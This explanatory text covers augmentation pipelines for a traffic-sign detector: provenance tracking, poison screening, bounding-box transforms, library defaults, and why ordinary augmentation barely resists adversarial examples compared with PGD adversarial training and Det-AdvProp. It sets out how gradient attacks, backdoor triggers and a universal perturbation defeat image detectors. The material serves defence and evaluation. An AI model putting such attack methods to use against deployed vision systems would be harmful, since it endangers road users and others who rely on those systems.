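Suppose a team wants to train a traffic-sign detector on 10,000 dashcam frames, some from its own cars and some from a supplier. It has to choose among the operations above and decide when to run each one, because some interfere with others if run in the wrong order. A sensible order is to record where the images came from, screen them for poison and set the test images aside before altering anything. Geometric changes come next, then colour and noise, then mixing, then adversarial perturbations if the team uses them, and finally training and testing. The software and default settings in this example are real.

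### Before altering any image

For each frame, the team records the source, date, place, camera, annotator and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. If the supplier's frames later turn out to contain a backdoor, the team can find them all, as long as every augmented copy carries its parent's identifier. A mosaic combines four frames, so it needs four identifiers. *Bounding Box Augmentation for Object Detection*, a guide from the open-source augmentation library Albumentations, describes how to attach extra data to each box. The library keeps the data with the box through every operation and deletes the data if it deletes the box. The guide's examples are video frame numbers and object identifiers, but a source identifier would work the same way.

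The team next screens the original files for poison, before augmenting them, because blurring or resampling can erase the regularities that a screening tool detects. Making 20 versions of every frame first would also leave the team with 200,000 images to screen instead of 10,000, including about 20 versions of each poisoned frame.

The images set aside for testing need screening too. If mislabelled stop signs like those in BadNets end up in the test set, a backdoored model's predictions will match the wrong labels and inflate its score. Screening will still miss some poisoned images, particularly clean-label ones, so the team can't assume that the remaining data is clean.

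The team then splits the data before augmenting it. For one of its detectors, NVIDIA suggests 70–80% for training, 10–15% for validation (comparing settings) and 10–15% for the final test. If the team augmented first and then split at random, practically every test image would have a near-copy in the training set, and the test would partly measure memorisation. Neighbouring video frames cause the same problem even without augmentation, because they show the same sign from almost the same spot, so the team should use the provenance records to split by place or by drive.

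Rare conditions make a dataset harder to split, because there may be too few foggy frames for training, validation and testing. In *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, Hammam, Krishnaswami Sreedhar and colleagues (2024) put simulated bad weather into the training set, which leaves the real examples free for validation and testing.

### Moving the boxes with the pixels

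A horizontal flip of an image W pixels wide moves a point at x to W − x. In an image 640 pixels wide, the edges of a box spanning x = 100–200 move to 540 and 440. The left edge has become the right one, so the software swaps them and stores 440–540.

Ultralytics makes a widely used family of YOLO detectors, and its training software flips half of all training images left to right by default. If the images show road signs, a left arrow would become a right arrow but keep its old label. A team could swap the labels of left and right arrows, but a mirrored "50" matches no real sign. In its lesson *Use Augmentation Carefully*, Ultralytics recommends turning the flip off when left and right matter.

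Rotation makes the boxes looser. A box of 100 by 100 pixels, turned by 15 degrees, needs an upright box of width

$$100\,(\cos 15^\circ + \sin 15^\circ) \approx 122,$$

and its area grows by a factor of $(\cos 15^\circ + \sin 15^\circ)^2 = 1 + \sin 30^\circ = 1.5$. For a round speed-limit sign, all of the extra area is background, since a circle 100 pixels across is still 100 pixels across after turning. The IoU between the loose box and a tight one is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A detector that learned to draw boxes this loose would still score a hit at the common threshold of 0.5. It would miss at six of the ten thresholds (0.5, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95) that the stricter form of mAP averages over.

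A 5-degree rotation increases the box's area by only 17%, which is one reason to keep rotations small. Another solution is to compute the new box from the object's outline. *Offline Data Augmentation*, in the documentation for NVIDIA's TAO training toolkit, describes this option, which uses outlines drawn by people or an automatic labelling tool. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to train models, has an image library called Torchvision. Its guide *Transforming images, videos, boxes and more* lists support for outlines and for both upright and rotated boxes.

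A more basic error is to specify the wrong box format. Albumentations accepts five. The PASCAL VOC format gives two opposite corners, so [100, 100, 200, 200] is a square 100 pixels wide. The COCO format gives one corner followed by width and height, so the same four numbers describe a square 200 pixels wide, with four times the area. Both readings are valid, so the software raises no error. According to Albumentations, this is the most common bounding-box bug. The quickest check is to look at a few augmented images with the boxes drawn on them. Ultralytics saves three batches of these at the start of every training run.

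Cropping can remove signs altogether. Albumentations has one random crop that always keeps at least one box and others that keep them all. Torchvision's equivalent, described in PyTorch's *RandomIoUCrop*, needs a separate cleaning step afterwards to remove the boxes that the crop has made invalid. This step should also remove their class labels, but according to PyTorch, it removes only the boxes if the user sets labels_getter, the option that locates the labels, to None. If the step removes the first of three boxes but leaves all three labels, the second sign can end up with the first sign's label.

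The team also has to decide how much of a sign must remain in the image for it to keep its box. The default minimum in Albumentations is zero, so a three-pixel sliver of red border is still labelled "stop". But a strict minimum removes the boxes from half-visible signs, which trains the detector to treat them as background. That might help an attacker who covers part of a sign.

### Colour, noise and mixing

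Noise should be added after geometric transforms, because rotating or resizing an image averages neighbouring pixels. When a new pixel falls midway between four old ones, the usual method averages all four, which halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Noise added with σ = 10 before a rotation would therefore reach the model with σ between 5 and 10, depending on the pixel. Order matters less for colour changes, though they take less computation after cropping, which leaves fewer pixels to process.

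Ultralytics' default colour settings are mild for hue and strong for saturation and brightness. Hue shifts by up to 0.015 of the colour wheel, or about 5 degrees. Red and blue are 120 degrees apart, so no red border will turn blue. Saturation varies by up to 70% and brightness by up to 40%. Ultralytics justifies the saturation setting with the example of a red traffic sign, which looks vivid in sunshine and faded in fog.

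If mixing comes after these steps, each photograph in a composite has its own lighting and angle. Ultralytics instead builds the mosaic first and then shifts and rescales the whole composite, which takes less computation because it warps one image instead of four. Either order produces valid labels as long as the boxes go through the same steps as the images.

Ultralytics applies mosaic to every training image by default and leaves mixup and CutMix off. Its versions of those two methods also differ from the ones researchers tested on classifiers. Mixup draws its weight from Beta(32, 32), so each image nearly always contributes between 38% and 62% of the blend. CutMix pastes a rectangle only where it overlaps no existing box, so it can't cover a labelled sign or hide a trigger stuck to one, although it may cut through signs in the photograph that supplies the rectangle. Borgnia and colleagues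 found that CutMix weakens poisoning in classifiers, but this placement rule is a reason not to assume the same for detectors.

Ultralytics turns mosaic off near the end of training because mosaic images don't look like the view from a windscreen. Ultralytics' *Configuration* lists a default of 100 epochs (full passes over the training set), with mosaic off for the last 10. Mixup, CutMix and copy-paste also stop then, while flips, colour changes and geometric changes continue. A run of 10 epochs or fewer never uses mosaic, which could mislead a team that tests its settings in short runs.

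Turning mosaic off for the last 10 epochs may also make a backdoor easier to learn, if mixing had been weakening the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. This is a conjecture, but the team could test it by planting a known backdoor and training twice, once with the default setting and once with mosaic on throughout.

### Where the adversarial step goes

Adversarial perturbations come last because the attack has to fit the exact image that the model will process. A later blur or resize would weaken the perturbation, and a later contrast increase of 40% would enlarge a perturbation from its budget of 8 to 11.2. The software also needs the model's current parameters to compute the perturbation, so this step has to run during training.

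The last operation, normalisation, subtracts an average from each colour value and divides the result by a standard deviation. The attack budget must be set in the original pixel units. The usual standard deviation for red, taken from ImageNet, is 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a programmer applies a budget of 8/255 to values that are already normalised, the real budget for red is 8 × 0.229, or about 1.8, out of 255. The detector would then train against a far weaker attack than the team reports.

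### Storing the copies or making them afresh

The team can apply the random operations once and save the results, or apply them each time the model loads an image. At 1 MB per frame, the original 10,000 frames fill 10 GB, and a saved set 20 times larger fills 200 GB. Applying the operations during loading needs no extra storage and produces a million different images over 100 epochs.

NVIDIA's *Quick prototyping with a small dataset* states that stored copies usually let a model converge in fewer epochs. But an epoch over 20 times as many images takes about 20 times as long, so fewer epochs may not mean less computing. NVIDIA recommends using both methods together and tested the combination on photographs of faulty circuit boards, though it did not test the models under attack. With 100 original images, mAP rose from 36% without augmentation to almost 79% with both methods. With 500 originals,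 it rose from 82% to over 95%. The gain shrank from 43 points to about 13 as the real data increased, so a team with 10,000 frames can expect a smaller gain.

Combining the methods can also apply the same operation twice. *Mosaic Augmentation*, a help page from Roboflow, which sells tools for image datasets, warns against storing mosaics when the training software makes its own. A mosaic of four stored mosaics would contain pieces of up to 16 photographs, and most of the signs in it would be tiny.

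Stored copies are easier to audit than fresh ones. A reviewer can open the exact images the model trained on, check their hashes and repeat the poison screening. With fresh copies, the reviewer has only a recipe and must be able to rerun it. However, somebody could tamper with the stored set after screening, so the hashes need to be kept elsewhere.

Rerunning the recipe takes more than the random seed, the number from which the software derives all its random choices. Three details of current software show why:

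- If Albumentations is installed on the computer, Ultralytics also applies blur, median blur, greyscale and a local contrast adjustment, each to 1% of images. No training setting turns this off, so two computers with identical settings files can train on different images.
- Ultralytics picks the other three photographs for a mosaic from recently loaded images, or from the whole dataset if the user keeps it in memory. A setting that people change for speed therefore also changes the training images.
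- NVIDIA removed TAO's command-line launcher in version 7.0, as NVIDIA's *Release Notes* record. Users now ask a coding agent to run the toolkit, and for stored augmentation the agent writes the script itself. An audit file should include that script as well as the settings.

Training on identical images does not guarantee an identical model. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* explains that some graphics-card operations add numbers in a varying order or choose their algorithm at run time, so gradients can differ slightly between runs with the same seed. TAO has had options to prevent this since version 7.0.1, though they slow training somewhat. Ultralytics turns on its deterministic mode by default.

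The sign team would probably do best to make fresh augmented copies and archive the originals, the settings, the list of installed software and a sample of augmented batches. If a regulator or customer needs to inspect every training image, the team will have to store them all.

### Choosing the policy

#### By hand

Most teams that train detectors set the policy by hand. Ultralytics' lesson proposes a test for each operation, which is whether the deployed camera could ever produce such an image. It also recommends training once with the defaults and then changing one setting at a time, always comparing on the same validation images. For the sign detector, that might lead to these choices:

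| Operation | Default in Ultralytics 8.4 | Sign detector | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | Half of images | Off | Mirrored arrows and digits keep their old labels |
| Hue | About ±5° | Off | Colour helps define the class |
| Saturation and brightness | ±70% and ±40% | Keep | Fog, dusk and faded paint |
| Rotation | Off | ±5° | Signs on leaning posts |
| Scale | 0.5 to 1.5 times | Keep | Signs at different distances |
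| Mosaic | Every image, except in the last 10 epochs | Keep | Small signs in varied surroundings |
| Mixup and CutMix | Off | Try one at a time | Possible effect on poison, unproven for this software |

The camera test is a good rule for ordinary accuracy but a poor one for security. No camera produces a mosaic, a mixup blend or the perturbations used in adversarial training, so a team that applied the rule strictly would rule out adversarial training.

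Advice on how strongly to augment also varies. Roboflow recommends its mildest preset for datasets under 500 images and its most aggressive one above 2,000, but NVIDIA presents heavy augmentation of 100 images as a success. The two companies use different detectors and data, and a team must run its own comparison to find out which advice fits.

Defaults also differ between detectors. NVIDIA's *RT-DETR* documents a detector with a different architecture, for which TAO applies colour distortion and cropping with a probability of 0.8 each and resizes at random. TAO has no mosaic setting for this detector. TAO's automatic tuning tool can adjust the two probabilities, which amounts to a small-scale policy search.

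Hammam and colleagues choose augmentations by first testing a driving model to find conditions where it does badly, such as lens flare at night. They then simulate those conditions on clear-weather photographs, fine-tune the model on them and evaluate it again. They use depth maps to wrap fog around the objects in a scene, and object outlines to add reflections to a wet road. Adjusting brightness can't produce these effects. Ultralytics points out that a darkened daytime photograph still shows a daytime scene. Hammam and colleagues report better detection in the conditions they targeted and conclude that the best strategy depends on the model and the data.

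#### By search or at random

AutoAugment automates the choice of augmentations. A controller program proposes a policy, which specifies pairs of operations with a probability and a strength for each. A small network trains with that policy, and the controller scores the policy by the network's accuracy on held-out images. Repeating this thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so most people reuse existing policies. The ones in torchvision, as Ultralytics notes, come from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a collection of house numbers), none of which is a road-sign dataset.

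RandAugment removes most of the search. It picks N operations at random from a fixed list and applies them all at the same strength M. Trying three values of N and ten of M takes 30 training runs. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength to each image, so there is nothing to tune.

AugMix sends copies of an image through several short chains of random operations, averages the results and blends the average with the original:

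$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,c_i(x).$$

Here $c_i$ is the i-th chain, the weights $w_i$ are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. The training loss also penalises the model for giving different answers to the original and its augmented versions. A classifier's label stays the same throughout. But on a detector's training image, two chains that shift the picture in different directions would leave two faint copies of each sign, and no single box would fit both. A detector can therefore use AugMix safely only if the chains don't move objects in the image.

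Ultralytics offers AutoAugment, RandAugment (the default) and AugMix only for classifiers. It also erases random rectangles only when training classifiers. An Ultralytics detector trained with the default settings is therefore not trained on images with hidden areas, although such training might help against patches.

All of these methods aim at accuracy on ordinary images or, in the case of AugMix, tolerance of natural distortions such as noise and fog, and none includes an attacker. An operation that improves average accuracy may do nothing against a perturbation computed for a particular model, as mixup's failure against repeated attacks showed. A search could instead score each candidate policy on attacked images, as DeepSweep does when it searches for operations that disable backdoors, but training and then attacking a model for each policy would multiply the compute required.

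### Training and the release test

Ultralytics measures the model on the validation images after each training epoch and keeps the version with the best score. Those images are normally clean, so an earlier or later version may resist attacks better. A team that cares about robustness should save several versions and attack each one on the validation images before choosing.

The team then runs the chosen model on the test set with all random augmentation off. It reports clean accuracy for each class, because an average can hide damage to a single class, as it did with BadNets. Next, the team must compute the attacks against the final model, because perturbations left over from an earlier version are likely to be weaker. It should report the attack budget, the number of signs that go undetected and the drop in mAP.

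To optimise a sticker over random transformations, the testers need gradients to pass through those transformations. Albumentations works on NumPy arrays and doesn't pass gradients. Kornia, a PyTorch library, is better suited because its augmentations are differentiable.

Backdoors are the hardest part of the test, because the team doesn't know what trigger to look for and the clean images contain none. The team can paste plausible triggers onto test signs, such as squares, stickers and faint wave patterns, and check whether any of them reliably changes the output. A pass rules out only the triggers the team tried. If the model fails any of these tests and the team changes the policy in response, it needs new test images for the next attempt, because the old ones have now influenced a training decision.

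## Ordinary augmentation against adversarial examples

Flips, noise and mixing take little compute, and most teams that train image models already use some of them, but experiments give little evidence that they protect against adversarial examples. Some ordinary augmentations help when the attacker has a tiny perturbation budget. At ε = 8/255, a common benchmark budget, gradient-based attacks in two separate studies still fooled the models on about 99% of images. Adversarial training takes much longer and usually lowers clean accuracy, so few teams would bother with it if ordinary augmentation protected their models.

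### Average loss and worst-case loss

Training with augmentation minimises the average loss over the random transformation τ. An attacker doesn't care about the average, because one bad change is enough. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, define the attacker's side as the probability that a wrong answer exists anywhere within distance ε of an image. If f(x) is the class the model predicts, this is

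$$R(\varepsilon)=P\big(\exists\,x' :\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x')\neq y\big).$$

A model can have both a low average loss and a high R(ε) if it misclassifies only a small fraction of the inputs near each image, but at least one near almost every image.

A linear score shows how large the gap can get. Let the score be $\sum_i w_i x_i$ over the d colour values of an image, with weights that all have the same size |w| but differ in sign. If random noise changes every value by +ε or −ε, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by

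$$\varepsilon|w|\sqrt{d}.$$

The attacker instead matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. Nothing cancels, and the score moves by

$$\varepsilon|w|\,d.$$

The attacker's change is therefore √d times as effective as a typical random one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common input size for detectors, it is about 1,100.

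Suppose each weight is 0.001, colour values run from 0 to 255, and a photograph of a stop sign scores 100 points above the threshold for "stop". Random changes of ±8 typically move the score by 3 points. An attacker limited to the same ±8 can move it by about 1,200 points, and can cross the threshold by changing each colour value by less than one level. Random noise would have to reach about ±258, more than the whole scale, to typically move the score by 100 points.

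Making more augmented copies doesn't close this gap, because random noise achieves even a tenth of the attacker's effect less than once in $10^{326}$ draws, by a standard probability bound (Hoeffding's inequality). The gap also doesn't show up in the training loss, because the noise only changes an image's score from 100 to about 97 or 103.

Real networks are nonlinear and have unequal weights. For unequal weights, the ratio is the sum of their absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is smaller when only a few values matter, but it would still be about 39 if just 1% of the 150,528 values had nonzero weights of equal size.

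Unlike noise, flips and rotations can change a pixel by far more than 8, but they have very few free parameters. A rotation has only its angle, so random rotations of a photograph form a single curve in the space of possible images, and there is no reason to expect the attacker's perturbation to lie near it. These operations can help only indirectly, by changing which features the model learns.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues measured a similar gap in real networks trained on CIFAR-10. They picked random points at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.1 from each test image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each colour value by less than half a level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The random points changed about 0.3% to 1% of predictions, depending on the augmentation. Under PGD attacks limited to the same distance, the models misclassified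 roughly 50% to 90% of images, including those they already had wrong.

### Testing each augmentation on its own

Several earlier papers had reported that mixup and CutMix improve adversarial robustness. For mixup, three papers reported better resistance to attack, but one that added it to adversarial training reported worse. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues noticed that all the studies they reviewed had combined the new method with classical augmentations such as flips and crops, and had fixed the share of images to augment. Some had also added adversarial training. Nobody could therefore tell which part of the training setup was responsible for the change in robustness.

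They therefore tested five newer methods separately: mixup, CutMix, cutout, manifold mixup (which blends the network's internal representations of two images instead of their pixels) and images generated by a diffusion model. They compared these with "classic" augmentation, a random combination of crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes. For each method, they trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They applied the augmentation to between 10% and 100% of the images, in ten steps, and averaged three training runs per setting. They then repeated the tests of the newer methods with classic augmentation added to half the images.

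The attack was 100-step PGD, with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and four budgets under $\ell_2$. The table gives their overall assessments relative to training without augmentation, mainly at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 and the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1. The last column comes from a separate measurement on CIFAR-10.

| Augmentation | Robustness, used alone | Clean accuracy, used alone | Robustness, with classic added | Copies closest to "non-robust" images |
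|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Much better | Much better | – | 13.4% |
| Mixup | Much worse | Slightly worse | Slightly better | 52.8% |
| Manifold mixup | Much worse | Much better | Slightly better | Not measured |
| CutMix | Much worse | Much better | Slightly better | 53.7% |
| Cutout | Slightly worse | Slightly better | Much better | 28.2% |
| Generated images | About the same | Much worse | Slightly better | 38.8% |

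Mixup combined with classic augmentation protected models less well than classic augmentation alone, and so did CutMix, manifold mixup and generated images. The mixup combination did beat no augmentation, and that comparison makes mixup look protective. The benefit reported in earlier papers probably came from the flips and crops. CutMix and manifold mixup also raised clean accuracy while making the model easier to attack, so a team that chose its policy by validation accuracy would have picked them despite the added vulnerability.

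The model also became more vulnerable as mixup or CutMix, used alone, altered a larger share of the images. The share had less effect when classic augmentation was added. Cutout's results hardly depended on the share.

The last column of the table is an attempt to explain the pattern. Earlier researchers had built two sets of CIFAR-10 images. One preserves features that an attack-resistant model uses, and the other preserves "non-robust" features, which predict the class well but mean nothing to people and are easy for an attacker to alter. For each method, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues took 10,000 augmented images and found each one's nearest neighbour among these two sets and the other augmented images. More than half of the mixup and CutMix images were closest to an image from the non-robust set.

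The ranking fits the attack results but is weak evidence for a cause. CutMix images were also the most likely to lie closest to a *robust* image (30.1%, compared with 8.8% for classic augmentation). The measure may partly reflect a lack of resemblance among CutMix images.

The differences in the table also disappear as the budget grows. At 8/255, PGD produced errors on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images for every augmentation and combination. The network and images were small, and a stronger attack might change the ranking at 1/255, but every method would still fail at 8/255.

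*AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for mixup on images of hand veins, which some security systems use to identify people. It compares 30 augmentation and label-softening methods on five vein datasets and seven architectures. Two of the architectures are vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and learn how the tiles relate. Mixing methods generally gave the best recognition but were often vulnerable to attack. For a ResNet-18 on one palm-vein dataset, mixup raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 93.90%. It lowered accuracy under FGSM, the single-step attack, from 40.93% to 18.80%, and under PGD from 30.45% to 4.87%.

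On the same dataset, flipping lowered clean accuracy to 79.50%, perhaps because the exact layout of the veins identifies the person. Adding flips to mixup helped on CIFAR-10 but would be a less attractive remedy here.

### Soft labels and weak attacks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *The Power of Many*, where they tested ten existing augmentations on a larger CIFAR-10 network. Without augmentation, the network classified 4.60% of images correctly under FGSM. Mixup raised that to 21.43% and CutMix to 23.43%. Under PGD, accuracy was only 6.22% with mixup and 4.89% with CutMix, and the best of the ten, a hybrid of the two, reached 13.73%. Mixup's inventors had found the same contrast between single-step and repeated attacks on ImageNet.

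Wang, Li and colleagues trace much of the gain to the labels rather than the images. Mixup softens the labels by blending them, and label smoothing does something similar without any mixing. For K classes it uses

$$y_k=\begin{cases}1-\lambda & \text{for the true class}\\[2pt] \dfrac{\lambda}{K-1} & \text{for every other class.}\end{cases}$$

With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the true class gets 90% and each of the others 1.1%.

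Without soft labels, mixup's accuracy under FGSM fell to 3.91%, lower than with no augmentation. CutMix kept more of its gain without them, at 14.52%. Adding soft labels raised accuracy from 6.37% to 43.48% with RandAugment, and from 4.60% to 16.67% with no augmentation. Combining random erasing, AugMix and soft labels gave 33.58% accuracy under PGD, which is high for a model not trained on adversarial examples, and 92.61% on clean images.

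There are good reasons to doubt it. The paper gives no budget for the PGD test, which used only ten steps. Some of the results also look wrong. PGD repeats the FGSM step, so at equal budgets it should reduce accuracy at least as much. Yet the unaugmented CIFAR-100 network scored 5.98% under PGD and 2.81% under FGSM, and an adversarially trained network scored 68.00% and 48.95%. Either the budgets differed or PGD was not working properly.

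Soft labels may themselves interfere with the attack by training the model to keep its class scores close together. This can leave FGSM and PGD with a weak or misleading gradient even though small perturbations that cause misclassification still exist. In that case the model is no safer, because an attacker with a better search method could still find them.

AutoAttack exists largely to catch such cases. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which uses it to measure vulnerability, describes its four parts:

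- two versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size, each maximising a different loss
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error
- the Square Attack, which needs no gradient

The paper also cites a checklist for sound evaluation, which includes using adaptive attacks, trying several kinds of attack, and checking that each has run long enough to converge. *The Power of Many* includes a gradient-free attack but neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack, so its 33.58% is best treated as an upper estimate.

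### Fourier-basis augmentation under AutoAttack

Kuiper did run AutoAttack's components on an ordinary augmentation, the random waves of Fourier-basis augmentation (AFA). The work is a student thesis, and it tests ResNet-18 models that AFA's inventors had trained on CIFAR-10. Some of the models combined AFA with TrivialAugment, or with PRIME, a set of random transformations designed against natural distortions. These are the accuracies at ε = 8/255, in per cent:

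| Other augmentation | AFA | Clean | Auto-PGD | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 95.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 59.19 | 0.00 |
| None | Yes | 94.69 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.13 | 76.92 | 0.27 |
| PRIME | No | 94.37 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.02 | 70.37 | 0.27 |
| PRIME | Yes | 94.54 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 72.18 | 0.46 |
| TrivialAugment | No | 96.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 59.30 | 0.00 |
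| TrivialAugment | Yes | 96.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 72.80 | 0.00 |

Kuiper also tested smaller budgets. Below 5/255, the model trained with AFA alone was the most robust to every attack. Above that, PRIME with AFA was slightly ahead. TrivialAugment had the highest clean accuracy and the least resistance to attack.

The thesis has a serious technical weakness, which Kuiper reports. The models required normalised colour values, but the first round of attacks supplied values between 0 and 1. Kuiper found the error late and had to rerun everything with weaker attacks to finish on time. The gradient-based attacks ran for 10 steps instead of the standard 100, and the Square Attack had 150 queries instead of 5,000.

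The near-zero scores remain valid, because the full attack should do at least as well as a weakened version that already succeeds on more than 98% of images. The Square Attack scores are less reliable, because more queries would have lowered them by an unknown amount. They may still be useful for estimating robustness to an attacker who can query the model only a few times and has no similar model on which to prepare the attack.

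Kuiper also compared the frequencies in the successful Auto-PGD perturbations at 8/255. Those against the AFA model contained less energy in the bands 4–10 and 22–32 and more in the bands 0–4 and 10–22 (higher numbers mean finer detail). The attack apparently shifted to frequencies where the model was still weak. AFA adds one random wave per colour channel at a time, whereas the attacker can combine many waves and choose the strength and position of each.

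### Tolerance of natural distortion

Augmentation helps much more reliably against fog, noise and poor cameras than against adversarial examples. Ofori-Oduro and Amer trained detectors on partly distorted copies of images, which raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN under fifteen distortions from 54.63 to 60.40 without lowering its clean score. Their YOLOv4 detector, trained on the COCO photographs, also scored 1.69 and 1.15 points higher on two driving datasets not used in its training.

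Standard augmentations helped a detector far less, even against natural distortion. On a YOLOv4 trained without its usual CutMix, mixup added 0.31 points, mosaic 0.60, AugMix 1.10 and CutMix 2.03, while random erasing lost 0.54. Ofori-Oduro and Amer's own method added 10.37. It helped most against the fifteen distortions used in its training. On YOLOv4 with its usual augmentation, it added 9.54 points on those fifteen and 5.62 on four new ones, including speckle noise and a different blur. An adversarial perturbation is even less like anything in the training set, and the attacker computes it after training has finished.

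Averaging scores across distortions also hides the worst case. Ofori-Oduro and Amer average mAP over all fifteen distortions at five strengths, and their method raised that average on COCO from about 38 to 46 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. An attacker who could only choose one of the fifteen distortions for the whole test set would choose zoom blur, under which the method raised mAP only from 18.43 to 22.69. Even with just fifteen options, this attacker reduces mAP to less than half the average. PGD has vastly more options and can choose a different perturbation for every image.

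Part of the confusion arises because researchers use "robustness" for both properties. Papakipos and Bitton, for example, describe tolerance of AugLy's edits as robustness against "adversarial attacks", although nobody had optimised those edits against a particular model.

The CIFAR-10 results from Wang, Li and colleagues show that augmentation can make a model much more robust to common distortions without making it more robust to gradient-based attacks. AugMix raised accuracy under common distortions from 44.01% to 67.14%, the best result of any method they tested, but lowered accuracy under FGSM from 4.60% to 3.75%. RandAugment raised accuracy from 16.28% to 53.33% against a gradient-free attack that alters individual pixels, but left it at 3.72% under PGD. A team that tested only common distortions, such as fog and noise, and the pixel attack would have concluded that both augmentations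 made its model more secure.

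## Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training replaces the random changes of ordinary augmentation with changes chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible. At each step, the software alters an image to make the current model misclassify it, then trains the model on the altered image with the correct label. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, PGD and AutoAttack made ordinarily augmented models misclassify almost every image. At the same setting, the best adversarially trained model in a 2026 comparison classifies 75% of attacked images correctly.

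Ordinary augmentation can leave detectors as vulnerable to adversarial attack as classifiers. van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, trained a YOLOv3 detector to find military and civilian vehicles, using flips, shifts, zooms, noise and brightness changes. They then computed a single perturbation at ε = 8/255, using only images of vehicles 1,500 metres away, and laid it over every video frame. It still cut the detector's mAP at the other distances by a median of more than 95%.

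### One training step

Ordinary augmentation minimises the average loss over random transformations. Adversarial training minimises the average, over the training images, of the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

*Auto-ART* (2026), which includes a review of the field, credits Madry and colleagues with this formulation and with the standard benchmark of ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The inner maximum depends on θ, so the worst perturbation for an image changes as the model learns. The formula assumes that the labels are correct, so poisoned training data is a separate problem.

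With PGD as the attack, one training step goes as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every colour value in the image.
2. Run the model on the altered image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient, and move the colour value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0–255, back to the limit.
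5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps, then update the model's weights to reduce its loss on the final image.

In symbols, the attack and the weight update are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big[x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^{t},\theta),y\big)\Big],\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^{K},\theta),y\big),$$

where Π is the clipping and η is the learning rate. Suppose a colour value is 120, ε is 8 and α is 2. The random start moves it to 125. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, so the software clips it to 128, where it stays until the gradient changes sign.

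Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with ten attack steps per weight update therefore takes 11 passes in each direction instead of one, so a one-day training run would take about 11 days.

The linear score from the stop-sign example shows why training on adversarial examples works better than training on noise. Random noise barely changed the score, so training had almost nothing to correct. The worst-case perturbation lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, far more than the stop sign's 100-point margin, so the loss becomes very large.

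To resist attacks, the model has to rely on features that differ strongly between classes, such as a large red area, and give up thousands of faint cues that an attacker could reverse. Shrinking all the weights equally wouldn't help, because the margin would shrink in proportion. Some of the faint cues help on clean images, which is one reason adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If the approximation is poor, the model can reduce its training loss by making the attack's gradients misleading, without becoming more robust. *Auto-ART* notes that this can happen with certain settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training. It also reports that AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found the published robustness more than 10 points too high.

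### Det-AdvProp: choosing which loss to attack

A detector's loss has one part for the classes and one for the boxes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{det}=\mathcal{L}_{cls}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{loc}.$$

An object detector's training loss is the sum of a classification part and a localisation part. An attacker can increase either part, but the two can require opposite changes to the same pixel. Chen, Xie and colleagues point out in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) that the two gradients also differ in size and can partly cancel out, so attacking the sum may produce a weak adversarial example.

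Their method, Det-AdvProp, makes two candidates for each image with a single FGSM step, one from each loss:

$$\hat{x}_{cls}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big[x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_{cls}\big],\qquad \hat{x}_{loc}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big[x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_{loc}\big].$$

Det-AdvProp keeps the candidate adversarial image with the higher total loss and trains the detector on both that image and the clean original. Batch normalisation layers rescale the network's internal values using a running mean and variance. Because adversarial images have different statistics from clean ones, Det-AdvProp keeps a second set of statistics for them and discards it after training. The finished detector is therefore no larger or slower, though training takes about three times as long.

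Chen and colleagues tested Det-AdvProp on six sizes of the EfficientDet detector. These are the gains in mAP over ordinary training:

| Test images | Det-AdvProp alone | Largest gain with AutoAugment added |
|---|---|---|
| Clean COCO photographs | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.1 |
| COCO with 15 natural distortions | 0.8 to 2.7 | 3.8 |
| PASCAL VOC, a dataset not used in training | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.3 |

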